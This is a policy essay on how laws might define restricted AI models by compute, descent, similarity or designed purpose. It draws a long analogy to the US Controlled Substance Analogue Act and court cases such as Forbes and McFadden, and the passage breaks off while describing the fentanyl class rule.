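# Defining restricted AI models by similarity to covered models and by designed purpose

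## How laws pick out AI models, and the gaps they leave

A law that restricts only some AI models must define which ones. Legislators have mostly defined them by the amount of computation a developer uses for training. The European Union's AI Act does this, as do California's and New York's laws on the most powerful models. Illinois has also enacted a law on such models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

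A line of this kind can miss a close copy of a restricted model, a retrained version, or a rival product that does the same things. To close these gaps, a law can extend its restrictions to models that resemble a restricted one or were designed for a restricted purpose. United States drug law has used both ideas since 1986 against controlled substance analogues, which are unlisted drugs that the law treats like listed ones.

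A *covered model* is a model that a law already restricts or regulates, either by name or because it meets a stated threshold. In a comparison with another model, the covered model is the *reference model*.

### What a model consists of

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs on a body of data are close to the desired ones. The architecture specifies the operations, their order and which weights each operation uses. A general-purpose model is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently.

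Lawyers and engineers do not always mean the same thing by "model". Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found the boundary between a model and the system around it unclear in many of them. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, and that a system is one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs and any further components. They apply two tests to each part of a chatbot: whether it is a component of the system, and whether it consists of trained parameters. The weights pass both tests, but the provider's standing instructions and a database that the chatbot searches do not. A small adapter, which is a set of extra weights trained and attached to a finished model, passes because it adjusts the model's parameters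 and does nothing by itself.

In their account, "architecture" has two senses. The broad sense is a design family, such as the transformer, to which nearly all leading language models belong. The narrow sense is the complete specification of the computation, and only this specification is part of the model. Two models said to share an architecture may therefore have the same complete specification or merely belong to the same design family.

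Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows with the size of the model and the amount of training data, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs*, and it also varies with the architecture and training method. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, and anyone can copy them.

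Much of the difficulty in defining restricted models arises because one developer pays heavily to train a model once, and others can then build on it cheaply. They can compress the model, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually on less data and for a narrower task. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). They can also use distillation, which means training another model on the original's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. A *derivative* is a model that someone makes by copying, altering or further training another model, or by distillation if the relevant law includes it.

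### What a definition has to achieve

A legal definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that need no regulation, given the law's objective, and under-inclusive if it omits cases that should be covered. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists six requirements for definitions, drawn from European and American law. The first two are that a definition be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive, and the others are that it be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. Precision is a constitutional matter in the United States, where people must have fair notice of what a law forbids. A statute is void for vagueness if they "must necessarily guess at its meaning", as the Supreme Court put it in 1926.

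Legal definitions involve a trade-off between flexibility and precision. A common solution is for the legislature to write a general definition into the statute and authorise an agency to issue a more detailed one, which the agency can update faster. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the research organisation Institute for Law and AI, describes how lagging updates undermined American export controls in the 1990s. The controls defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second, and ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold. The government raised it repeatedly, until the measure itself became obsolete and the controls were ineffective for several years.

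American agencies also have less freedom to interpret ambiguous statutes since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright*, because courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading. An agency that interpreted "frontier model" to include similar models would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if Congress had clearly authorised it to do so.

### Six ways to identify a restricted model

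*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, compares possible criteria for selecting AI models by when the quantity each one uses becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it.

A list of named models is the easiest definition to apply, at least while suppliers label their products honestly. But nobody can list a model before it exists or its developer announces it, and every addition requires a new legal act. The European Commission has a somewhat similar power to designate individual models as posing systemic risk, even when they fall below the Act's compute threshold. A list also gives no principle for deciding whether a new model belongs on it. Sun and colleagues point to ISO 704, an international standard on terminology, which treats a definition that only lists instances as inadequate.

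Compute thresholds dominate because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and often does so anyway for its budget. Operators of data centres can help to verify it. The numbers vary from law to law:

- The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, though a developer may argue otherwise.
- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies above 10^26 FLOP to models that their developers trained on broad data and designed for generality of output.
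- New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, combines 10^26 FLOP with a compute cost above $100 million, and adds models distilled from those that meet both conditions.
- The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI companies prohibits certain transactions above 10^25 FLOP, or above 10^24 for systems trained primarily on biological sequence data.

Checking a model's compute is easy only if the records are good. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute behind a model, and that a developer could attribute part of it to other models or to wasted effort. Some proposals add a test of the developer's size. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, would place its main duties on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, according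 to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Revenue is easy to verify, but it describes the company rather than the model, so a revenue test could miss someone with no revenue who downloads a copy of a powerful model.

Capability is closer to what legislators care about, but it is much harder to establish. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which the Trump administration has since rescinded, covered models that performed well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Other definitions are relative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad suite of tests is no more than a year behind the best, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill still in a House committee in September 2026, would base duties on what a system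 can do, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Schuett rates capability definitions as precise and practicable, whereas the Institute for Law and AI considers capabilities far harder to measure than compute. They disagree less than they seem to, because they have different kinds of capabilities in mind. Schuett's examples are mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether a machine can physically act on its surroundings. The institute means the varied abilities of general-purpose models, for which good tests are notoriously difficult to build. However hard the measurement is, a developer can generally do it only after training, which is too late for a rule about whether the training may go ahead.

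A model descends from a covered model if someone made it from one. Developers who fine-tune a model know before they start whether theirs will descend from a covered one, because they begin with the original model's weights. Developers who plan to distil a model also know in advance. Outsiders need training records or must infer the origin from the finished model, and a developer who wants to hide the origin will not volunteer the records.

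A regulator can judge whether a model is similar to a covered model without knowing its history, but has to compare the two. *Structural similarity* is likeness in architecture, weights or internal representations, and comparing weights requires access to both sets. *Behavioural similarity* is likeness in what two models can do or in the answers they give. To assess it, an examiner needs to run both models on the same tests and decide how close the results must be to count as similar. Architectures can be compared on paper before training. Trained weights and behaviour exist only afterwards, although a law can call for a forecast, as an early draft of California's SB 1047 did.

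*Designed purpose* is the use for which someone made or adapted a model, as shown by evidence about how it was made and supplied. Checking it is more like an investigation than a measurement, because the evidence is in internal plans, the choice of training data, instructions and advertising. Some of this evidence may exist before training, but advertising usually comes later. Schuett's closest category is application, meaning what a system is used for. He thinks application is easy to define precisely for something like facial recognition by police, but expects it to be less useful for systems distinguished by their generality.

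The Institute for Law and AI discusses two further elements that can supplement these six. One is deployment context, such as the number of users, which nobody knows until the model is in use. The other, which it calls epistemic, separates models that regulators understand from those they do not. The Toxic Substances Control Act works this way, treating a chemical as new and requiring a licence for it if it is absent from the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory. Models would leave such a category as regulators became familiar with them, but someone would still have to define familiarity.

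### A proxy for a proxy

The Institute for Law and AI and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) both describe training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute matters to legislators because it tends to rise with capability, and capability tends to rise with risk, but neither relationship always holds.

The link between compute and capability weakens over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3×10^25 a year from now at the slow end of that range, and less than 2×10^24 at the fast end. Distillation further lowers the compute needed for anyone with access to a strong model's outputs. Capability can also come from how people run a finished model, for instance by letting it compute for longer on each question, and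 *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that training thresholds miss all such cases.

Capability is also an imperfect guide to risk because risk depends on who has access to a model and what they do with it. A very capable model may pose little danger if its users are careful, and a narrow model with poor general scores may still be dangerous in one field, depending on its training data. Measuring risk directly would avoid both proxies, but the Institute for Law and AI considers this even harder than measuring capability.

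Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest that a threshold might give developers an incentive to stop training when they reach it, which could leave their models more error-prone than if they had trained them further.

Few of the critics conclude that compute thresholds are useless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) would keep them as an initial filter that identifies models for closer study, and the California report reaches much the same view. This approach can address over-inclusion, because closer study can clear a harmless model that exceeded the threshold. It doesn't address under-inclusion, because a dangerous model below the threshold is never studied unless the law provides another way to select it, such as the European Commission's power of designation. Tests of descent, similarity and purpose could also be used to select such models.

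### Six hypothetical models

Suppose a law covers R, a general-purpose model, because its developer trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP. The table lists six other models to consider in deciding how far the law should extend. The last column gives each maker's own compute as a share of R's.

| Model | What it is | Maker's own training compute (FLOP) | Share of R's |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | The reference model | 2×10^26 | – |
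| A | A compressed copy of R | Little or none | – |
| B | R after fine-tuning on virology papers | 4×10^24 | 2% |
| C | An independently trained model with R's published architecture, far weaker than R | 10^25 | 5% |
| D | A smaller model of another architecture, trained on R's outputs, that scores close to R | 2×10^25 | 10% |
| E | A rival's independent model that matches R | 5×10^25 | 25% |
| F | R unchanged, on sale with instructions and advertising for a forbidden use | None | – |

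A statute that sets a compute threshold has to specify which computation counts toward it. B's fine-tuning took 4×10^24 FLOP, but R's training and the fine-tuning together took 2.04×10^26. For D, the count could also include the computation R performed to produce the outputs D learned from. The California report lists distillation and the large-scale use of synthetic data among the practices that have made compute accounting complex. This problem does not arise for E, because its developer took nothing from R. E needed a quarter of R's compute, and at the rates Barnett cites, general progress in training methods would produce that reduction in roughly four to fifteen months.

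## The test for controlled substance analogues

Lawmakers dealt with near-copies of restricted drugs long before AI models. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 lists drugs by chemical name in five schedules. Chemists who supplied the illegal market soon learned to alter a listed drug slightly, so that it kept most of its effect but was no longer on any schedule. *Ending the Creation of “Legal” Synthetic Drugs* (Brisson, 2020) describes the best-known episode. In the 1970s and 1980s, amateur chemists made a heroin substitute called MPPP, but controlled its temperature and acidity so badly that they also produced MPTP, a poison that causes the symptoms of late-stage Parkinson's disease. Hundreds of people in California unknowingly injected MPTP. The federal government could not prosecute anyone for making or selling it because it was not on a schedule.

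Congress first let the Attorney General list a drug temporarily, for a year plus an extension of up to six months. Chemists could still create new drugs faster than the Attorney General could list them, so in 1986 Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, or Analogue Act, which supplements the lists with a standard. A court compares an unlisted drug with a listed one and, if they are similar enough in the ways the Act specifies, treats the unlisted drug as if it were listed.

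### The statutory definition

The definition is in section 802(32) of title 21 of the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code* (2024). It has three limbs, with the word "or" before the last:

- Structure: the substance's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in schedule I or II.
- Effect: it stimulates or depresses the central nervous system, or causes hallucinations, in much the same way as a drug in schedule I or II, or more strongly.
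- Claimed or intended effect: a particular person represents that it has such an effect, or intends it to.

Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Schedule II drugs have medical uses but carry the next highest risk.

The effect limb has no upper bound, so a drug ten times stronger than the listed one still qualifies. The limb on claimed or intended effect depends on the person as well as the substance, so a powder can satisfy it when a dealer promises customers a high but not when a laboratory supplier promises nothing. The wording does not clearly require the structure and effect comparisons to use the same listed drug, although prosecutors normally use one drug for both.

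The definition excludes drugs that are already on a schedule, drugs with an approved new drug application, and research use under an exemption for investigational drugs. It also excludes a substance "to the extent not intended for human consumption" before such an exemption takes effect. Under a neighbouring provision, a court can find that a chemical is an analogue even if the government already monitors it because people use it to make illegal drugs.

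Under section 813, federal law treats an analogue as a schedule I drug to the extent that it is intended for human consumption, even if the drug it resembles is in schedule II. Fentanyl is in schedule II because doctors use it for pain, so an unlisted analogue of fentanyl can face stricter control than fentanyl itself.

### "And" or "or"

In *United States v. Forbes*, a Colorado case, Babcock (1992) held that a substance is an analogue only if it has a similar structure and also has, or is claimed or intended to have, a similar effect. The judge rejected the government's argument that each limb is sufficient by itself, although that is the ordinary grammatical reading of the "or" before the last limb.

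Babcock's argument was partly grammatical. Both limbs on effect begin with "which", and he read that word as referring to "chemical structure" in the first limb, so that both add conditions to the first. The reading is strained, since the drug, not its structure, stimulates people. Babcock claimed only that the statute was "at best" ambiguous.

His argument from consequences is stronger. If a similar effect were enough, concentrated alcohol or caffeine would be an analogue. If a seller's claim were enough, powdered sugar sold as cocaine would be an analogue, and the Act would become a law against counterfeit drugs. The table applies both readings to simple cases, assuming in each that the seller means people to consume the substance.

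| Substance | Similar structure? | Similar effect? | If any limb is enough | If structure and effect are both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated caffeine | No | Yes | Analogue | Not an analogue |
| Powdered sugar sold as cocaine | No | Claimed only | Analogue | Not an analogue |
| An inactive chemical relative of a listed drug, with no claims made for it | Yes | No | Analogue | Not an analogue |
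| The same inactive relative, sold as a stimulant like cocaine | Yes | Claimed only | Analogue | Analogue |
| A listed drug with a slightly altered molecule and the same effect | Yes | Yes | Analogue | Analogue |

The legislative history also favoured the defendants. A Senate proposal of 1985 would have covered a substance that either had a similar structure or was "specifically designed" to produce a similar effect. The House bill of 1986 had the same three limbs as the final Act but put "and" after the structure limb, and the House committee explained in its report that coffee would not be covered because it does not chemically resemble a controlled drug. Congress dropped the "and" from the final Act, and Babcock could find no explanation for the change. He treated the House report as the best evidence of what Congress meant, and added that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal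 statute in the defendant's favour.

Most federal courts that have decided the question agree with him. In the Third Circuit's *United States v. Hodge* (2003), which was close to the powdered-sugar example, the defendant had sold a mixture of candle wax and flour as crack cocaine, and the court held that it was not an analogue. Other courts have assumed this reading without deciding the question. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Demott* (2018) calls the wording "arguably unclear" but assumes, as all the parties accepted, that the prosecution must show both similarities. The question before the U.S. Supreme Court in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) also described the definition as requiring both, but the government had conceded the point for that case and the justices did not decide it.

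The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) describes an analogue as having a similar "effect or chemical composition". Taken literally, this means that either similarity is enough, a reading most courts reject.

Under the majority reading, a new drug that acts like heroin but has an unrelated structure is not an analogue, however dangerous it is. If the House report is a fair guide, Congress accepted this gap because it was targeting chemists who alter listed molecules.

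The same part of the Code combines similarity and purpose differently for anabolic steroids. Section 802(41)(C) applies to a substance that is not on the list of steroids but is "derived from" a listed one or has a substantially similar structure. The substance counts as a steroid if someone made it intending to produce a drug that promotes muscle growth or acts like testosterone. It also counts if someone has marketed it, or intends to, in a way that suggests it has such effects. Herbs and certain dietary ingredients are exempt, but anyone who relies on that exemption must present evidence for it.

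The steroid rule is closer than the Analogue Act to a test of designed purpose. It can apply to a substance derived from a listed steroid even if the two are not similar, and it refers directly to what the maker intended when manufacturing the substance. The prosecution does not have to show that the finished substance builds muscle.

### Proof that people were meant to consume it

Until 2018, section 813 required intended human consumption without indicating how to prove it. Congress then added a list of factors. Under GovInfo's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues*, the official text of the section, a court may consider these along with anything else that is relevant:

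- how the seller marketed, advertised and labelled the substance;
- whether it is known to work for the advertised purpose;
- the difference between its price and the normal price of the product it is supposed to be;
- diversion from legitimate channels, and secret import, manufacture or distribution;
- whether the defendant knew or should have known that people would inject, inhale, swallow or otherwise directly take it;
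- whether anyone made, sold or marketed it with the intent to avoid existing drug laws.

Several of these factors help a court check whether a product's stated purpose is genuine. Brisson describes foil packets of supposed potpourri, named Scooby Doo Snax and scented like bubble gum, that contained a synthetic imitation of cannabis and were labeled "not for human consumption". A court can ask whether the contents work as potpourri and whether people who want potpourri pay as much as the packets cost.

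Stephen McFadden's business shows how such evidence accumulates. He supplied "bath salts", a street name for stimulant powders, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, he sold them under names such as "Speed" and "The New Up" and compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. The store's owner paid $15 a gram and resold the powder for $30 to $70. Even McFadden's price, equal to $15,000 a kilogram, is implausible for a bath product. Yet many of his packets were labeled as not for human consumption, and others had labels that listed controlled drugs and denied that the product contained them or their analogues.

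Under section 813(c), also added in 2018, evidence that nobody marketed, advertised or labelled a substance for human consumption is not enough by itself to establish that it was not intended for consumption. The seller writes the label, at almost no cost, and benefits if a court believes it. An honest supplier of laboratory chemicals can still use the label as evidence, together with a customer list of laboratories and an ordinary price. The prosecution still has to prove the intended use.

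The factors concern why someone supplies a substance, and only some concern its design. The factor on avoiding drug laws is the most direct evidence about design because it applies to manufacture and formulation as well as sale. But it shows an intent to avoid the law, which is not quite the same as an intent for people to consume the product.

### Comparing molecules without an agreed measure

Brisson observes that "substantially similar" has no accepted scientific definition and that the Act does not supply one. Each side therefore calls experts, who choose the features they consider important and compare those. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued in its brief in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) that the federal appeal courts had adopted several markedly different tests of structural similarity. It blamed both the wording of the Act and the lack of scientific consensus.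 The association was backing the defendant, but the records of individual cases support much of its complaint.

The drug in *Forbes* was alphaethyltryptamine (AET), which the government compared with two schedule I hallucinogens, dimethyltryptamine (DMT) and diethyltryptamine (DET). All three molecules share a core of two fused rings with a two-carbon chain leading to a nitrogen atom. That nitrogen carries two methyl groups (one carbon each) in DMT and two ethyl groups (two carbons each) in DET. In AET, the nitrogen carries two hydrogen atoms, and a single ethyl group is attached to the chain at the carbon next to the nitrogen.

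Whether AET is similar to DMT and DET depends on what one compares. AET and DMT each have 12 carbon, 16 hydrogen and 2 nitrogen atoms, so they are identical by atom count. Their ring systems also make them close relatives. But chemists classify AET as a primary amine, because its chain nitrogen is bonded to one carbon, and DMT and DET as tertiary amines, because their chain nitrogen is bonded to three. This difference can affect how a molecule behaves in the body.

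A percentage does not solve this problem. The chemist Alexander Shulgin, in one of the books he wrote with his wife Ann, recalled a trial in southern California at which a forensic chemist told a confused jury that two things were substantially similar if they were more than 50% identical. Shulgin thought this absurd, and asked whether a right hand was more than 50% identical to a right foot. A percentage has no meaning until someone decides what to count and how much weight to give each difference. AET and DMT, for example, are 100% identical by one count, even though they differ in a basic chemical classification.

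Experts also treat similar effects as evidence of similar structure. In *Forbes*, witnesses on both sides agreed that structural similarity should be judged partly by a molecule's hallucinogenic and stimulant activity, because similar structures tend to have similar effects. Babcock took this as support for reading the limbs together. It also makes the two requirements less independent than they look, because evidence of a similar effect can help the prosecution prove both.

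### *United States v. Forbes*

The Upjohn company originally sold AET as an antidepressant called Monase, but withdrew it because of toxic side effects. Babcock wrote that Upjohn launched it in 1960 and withdrew it several years later. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1994), Upjohn launched it in 1961 and withdrew it less than a year later because it caused agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. In 1992 anyone could still buy AET from two chemical manufacturers, and Damon Forbes and his co-defendants had allegedly ordered theirs by mail from one of them.

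The government's main scientific witness was Frank Sapienza, a chemist at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). He considered AET substantially similar to DMT and DET because all three are tryptamines and produce some hallucinogenic and stimulant activity. He conceded that one could not synthesise AET from DMT or DET, and that reputable scientists disagreed even about how to judge similarity.

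Two defence experts, the University of Colorado neuropharmacologists James Ruth and Charles Duncan, concluded that AET was not substantially similar in structure to either molecule and could not be made from either by minor tinkering. They also said its effect was not similar, and Ruth testified that it acted on the nervous system through a different mechanism. A second DEA chemist, Roger Ely, agreed with them about structure because of the difference between primary and tertiary amines.

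Police in Boulder had arrested Forbes in 1990 for distributing AET, but Colorado had no analogue law, so the local prosecutor referred the case to federal authorities. A federal prosecutor declined it after reading Ely's report, and Forbes obtained the papers recording that decision through his state case. A DEA memorandum from the same year acknowledged "great diversity of opinion" about whether the Act covered AET. Two years later, the same federal prosecutor's office prosecuted Forbes for the same alleged conduct.

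Babcock dismissed the charges because the Act, as applied to AET, did not give fair notice. He also found that it left police and prosecutors free to enforce it arbitrarily, which is a separate ground for holding a criminal law void for vagueness.

On the question of notice, he compared the case with two others in which the defendants had lost. One concerned the term "cocaine base", whose meaning a person could have learned from chemists, and the other concerned the unmarked boundary of a military reservation, which a person could have found from public information. In this case, nobody could find out whether AET was substantially similar to DMT, because the experts agreed on neither the answer nor a method for reaching it, and guilt would depend on which expert the jury believed.

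On enforcement, he pointed out that nothing had changed between 1990 and 1992 except the prosecutors and the chemists they chose. The government had left AET off the schedules for about thirty years and had not prosecuted the company that sold it. It also had not offered any principled reason for singling out these buyers.

Babcock also relied on the purpose of the Act. Congress had aimed at underground chemists who design new drugs to evade the schedules, and these defendants had designed nothing. An earlier appeal court decision, *United States v. Granberry* (1990), had upheld the Act because it plainly applied to drugs "chemically designed to be similar to controlled substances". Babcock wrote that AET was obviously not such a drug, because Upjohn had developed it as an antidepressant. He also claimed that AET existed before the drugs it supposedly imitated. This is doubtful, since a chemist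 first made DMT in 1931, but Upjohn did sell AET before Congress put DMT and DET on the schedules in 1970. Upjohn's purpose in designing AET thus helped to decide the case, although the definition of an analogue does not mention design.

The government answered that similarity was a question of fact for the jury. Babcock agreed that it would be at trial, but he had to decide whether the law had given the defendants adequate warning beforehand, and a later jury verdict cannot provide that warning.

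The DEA soon used the simpler remedy of scheduling AET. According to Erowid's *AET Legal Status*, it placed the drug on schedule I under the emergency procedure on 12 March 1993, less than four months after the hearing in *Forbes*, and permanently in September 1994. By 2002, prosecutors were using AET as a reference drug. According to Counsel Stack's *Opinion and Order*, the trial court's ruling in a Virginia case, they accused Richard Klecker of dealing in AMT as an analogue of AET.

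### Why other vagueness challenges failed

Forbes won in a trial court, whose rulings do not bind other judges. Judge Babcock also limited his decision to what he called the case's "unique facts". Appeals courts have generally upheld the Act.

The rulings differ partly because the challenges differed. A defendant can attack a law on its face, as too vague in general, or as applied to particular conduct. The Fifth Circuit rejected facial attacks in 1989 and 1990. Babcock did not disagree with those decisions. He accepted that "substantially similar" might be clear enough in other cases, and held only that it had no core meaning for AET. Most defendants cannot show a record like the one in the AET case, where government chemists testified on opposite sides and prosecutors had earlier refused to prosecute the same person for the same conduct.

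But appeals courts have also rejected as-applied challenges to the Act. In *United States v. Carlson* (1996), the defendants relied on *Forbes* and argued that the Act did not define similar structure or similar effect. The Eleventh Circuit rejected their claim, as the Sixth Circuit had rejected a similar one in 1993.

The Eleventh Circuit later considered GBL, a chemical that has no pharmacological effect of its own but that the body quickly converts into the depressant GHB. The court quoted the trial judge, who saw no reason for anyone to swallow GBL except to get the effects of GHB, and it too rejected the vagueness challenge. A scientific dispute about whether a substance "has" an effect that appears only after digestion matters less if everyone who takes it knows what will happen.

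Klecker's appeal raised a problem closer to the one in *Forbes*. The Fourth Circuit considered whether the Act was too vague as applied to "Foxy", a drug that the government compared with DET. The court acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether the two molecules were substantially similar, but it still upheld his conviction. Disagreement between experts is therefore not enough to make the Act void for vagueness. Juries settle such disagreements in many other kinds of case, and if a single dissenting expert could defeat a prosecution, any defendant who could afford to hire one would avoid conviction.

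*Forbes* is still a warning about the extreme case, in which even the government's own specialists disagree. It also relied on a view of the Act that is no longer correct. Babcock thought the definition required no *scienter*, or guilty state of knowledge, so a person could be guilty without knowing that the drug resembled an illegal one.

### What a defendant must know

McFadden argued at his trial that he did not know the law regulated his powders as analogues. He wanted the jury told that it could convict only if he knew the substances had the characteristics of an analogue, including the relevant structures and effects. The government wanted the jury to consider only whether he had knowingly distributed a substance that was in fact an analogue, intending people to consume it. The judge gave an instruction between the two, which did not require McFadden to know the substances' structure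 or legal status. The jury convicted him on all nine counts, and the Fourth Circuit affirmed, holding that the Act's only mental element was the intent that people consume the substance.

The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in June 2015. Justice Thomas's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, starts with the Controlled Substances Act, which makes it a crime "knowingly or intentionally" to distribute a controlled substance. "Knowingly" applies to both the substance and the act of distributing, so a defendant must know that he is dealing with a controlled substance. Under the Analogue Act, courts must treat an analogue as a schedule I drug, but the Act does not remove the knowledge requirement, so the prosecution has to prove the same knowledge about an analogue.

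The government can do so in two ways. One is to prove that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, either because it was on a schedule or because the Analogue Act treated it as if it were, even if he did not know which substance it was. Thomas gives the example of a courier who knows that his white powder is a listed drug but not which one.

The other way is to prove that the defendant knew the features that make the substance an analogue. Someone who knows that a powder's structure and effect are substantially similar to those of a listed drug can be guilty without ever having heard of the Analogue Act. The same applies to someone who knows he is selling heroin but does not know that heroin is on a schedule. Ignorance of the law is normally no defence for someone who knows the facts that make the conduct illegal.

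The Court rejected both sides' arguments. The government argued that it was enough for a defendant to know that some law regulated the substance. This was too broad, because it would cover a seller who knew only that a product broke a labelling or import rule. McFadden argued that only knowledge of the substance's features was enough, relying on *Staples*, an earlier case about what the owner of a machine gun must know. The Court found that the statute in *Staples* was worded differently and, as SCOTUSblog notes, relied more on *Bryan*, a precedent about ignorance of the law. It then sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the faulty jury instruction had affected the verdict.

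Prosecutors seldom have a confession, so they prove knowledge from circumstances. The Court mentioned concealment, evasive behaviour towards the police, earlier arrests that had put a defendant on notice, and knowledge that a substance produces a similar high or that customs officers seize it. McFadden's labels could also count against him, because a person who lists controlled drugs on a packet and denies that the contents are analogues of them is evidently aware of the Analogue Act.

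Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but not with everything the Court said about knowing a drug's identity. In his view, a defendant must know that the substance is controlled, and knowing its name may not show that. He gave the example of dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, which are both cough suppressants and both recreational drugs. Only hydrocodone is controlled, and many people would not know that. For a famous drug such as heroin, knowing the name is strong evidence of knowing that it is controlled. Analogues are usually obscure, so this inference is weakest in the cases the Act was written to cover.

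McFadden had also warned that the Act would be too vague unless the Court adopted his interpretation. The Court replied that the statute was unambiguous and that, in any case, a knowledge requirement eases concerns about vagueness by narrowing the law and limiting prosecutors' discretion. Such a requirement also helps with fair notice, because people who know that a law applies to them don't have to guess whether it does.

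The knowledge requirement in *McFadden* gives only limited help with the similarity test. If chemists cannot agree whether two structures are substantially similar, it is unclear how a video-store supplier could *know* that they are. Proof that he knew the substance's features is most convincing in easy cases, where a small change to a well-known molecule has left its effect intact. In hard cases, prosecutors are likely to use evidence such as concealment to show that he knew the substance's legal status, but believing that a substance is probably illegal is different from knowing that it is controlled. Forbes would have had a good defence after *McFadden*, because he had seen government papers from which he could conclude that AET was not an analogue.

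The requirement also does little for people who want to comply. It protects those who make an honest mistake from punishment, but a manufacturer still needs a clearer standard or an official ruling to know in advance whether a new product falls within the definition. The same would be true for the developer of an AI model under a law with a similar test.

### The cost of deciding case by case

The Analogue Act does not produce a list of analogues. Brisson explains that even if one jury has found that a substance is an analogue, the government must prove it again in the next case. Each trial needs experts on structure and effect, and a prosecutor could complete several ordinary drug cases in the time one analogue case takes. She argues that prosecutors with heavy caseloads therefore tend to pass over analogue cases. According to the Congressional Research Service, the DEA has also said that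 treating substances as analogues may control them less effectively than putting them on a schedule.

But scheduling is slow, and it gives sellers warning. In an Arizona case that Brisson describes, the defendants switched to other unlisted drugs as soon as the DEA issued its final order temporarily listing mephedrone. Because sellers can always switch to another unlisted drug, lists need to be supplemented by a law like the Analogue Act.

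Brisson calls the Act useless for dismantling the sources of these drugs, because production has moved from makeshift American laboratories to factories in Asia. That is a fair criticism of the Act's reach, but the problem is mostly jurisdiction, since even a perfectly precise definition would not bring a foreign chemist before an American court.

One of her proposals is a national DEA database that would continuously collect information about analogues. If it recorded how courts and government chemists had classified each substance, it could reduce the problem in *Forbes*, where officials' disagreement was recorded in internal papers that most buyers would never see. It would not help with a molecule nobody had yet examined.

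Members of Congress have also tried to use the similarity test to schedule drugs. The SITSA Act, a 2017 bill that did not become law, would have created a sixth schedule, called schedule A. A substance would have qualified if its structure was substantially similar to that of a drug on any of the five existing schedules *and* it had an actual or predicted stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect. The bill thus restored the "and" that had disappeared in 1986. Because the effect could be a predicted one, the government could have acted before anyone had tested the drug on people.

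In July 2025, Congress permanently placed a whole class of fentanyl's chemical relatives on schedule I. The Analogue Act remained in force, and the Congressional Research Service noted that month that the Act may still apply to unscheduled synthetic opioids related to fentanyl.

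## Banning drugs by chemical class or by effect alone

A legislature can avoid a new comparison in every trial by using only one half of the analogue test. It can ban a set of molecules based only on their structure, or ban all substances based only on whether they have a certain effect. The United States now bans relatives of fentanyl by structure. Since 2016, the United Kingdom has banned the supply of "legal highs" (a trade name for unlisted recreational drugs) based on their effect.

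### The fentanyl class

In February 2018, the DEA temporarily placed "fentanyl-related substances" in schedule I as a class. Congress extended the order several times and made it permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act, which the president signed on 16 July 2025. This kind of rule is a *class definition*, which restricts every item with stated features, without case-by-case comparison.

At the centre of a fentanyl molecule is a piperidine ring, made of five carbon atoms and one nitrogen. The nitrogen holds a phenethyl group, which is a benzene ring on a two-carbon chain. On the opposite side of the piperidine ring is another nitrogen, which holds a second benzene ring (the "aniline ring") and a three-carbon propionyl group. Propionyl is one of many acyl groups, which attach through a carbon atom that is double-bonded to oxygen. U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025)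 lists five changes to this molecule:

| Paragraph | Part of fentanyl | Listed change |
|---|---|---|
| A | Benzene ring of the phenethyl group | Replacement by any other single ring, with or without further additions to it |
| B | Phenethyl group | Addition of alkyl, alkenyl, alkoxyl, hydroxyl, halo, haloalkyl, amino or nitro groups |
| C | Piperidine ring | Addition of any group in B, or of an ester or ether |
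| D | Aniline ring | Replacement by any aromatic single ring, with or without further additions to it |
| E | Propionyl group | Replacement by another acyl group |

A compound is in the class if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of these changes. A chemist can decide the question in four steps:

1. Identify the compound and draw its structure.
2. Check whether the Attorney General has already scheduled it individually, or whether another schedule names it. If so, that listing applies and the compound is outside the class.
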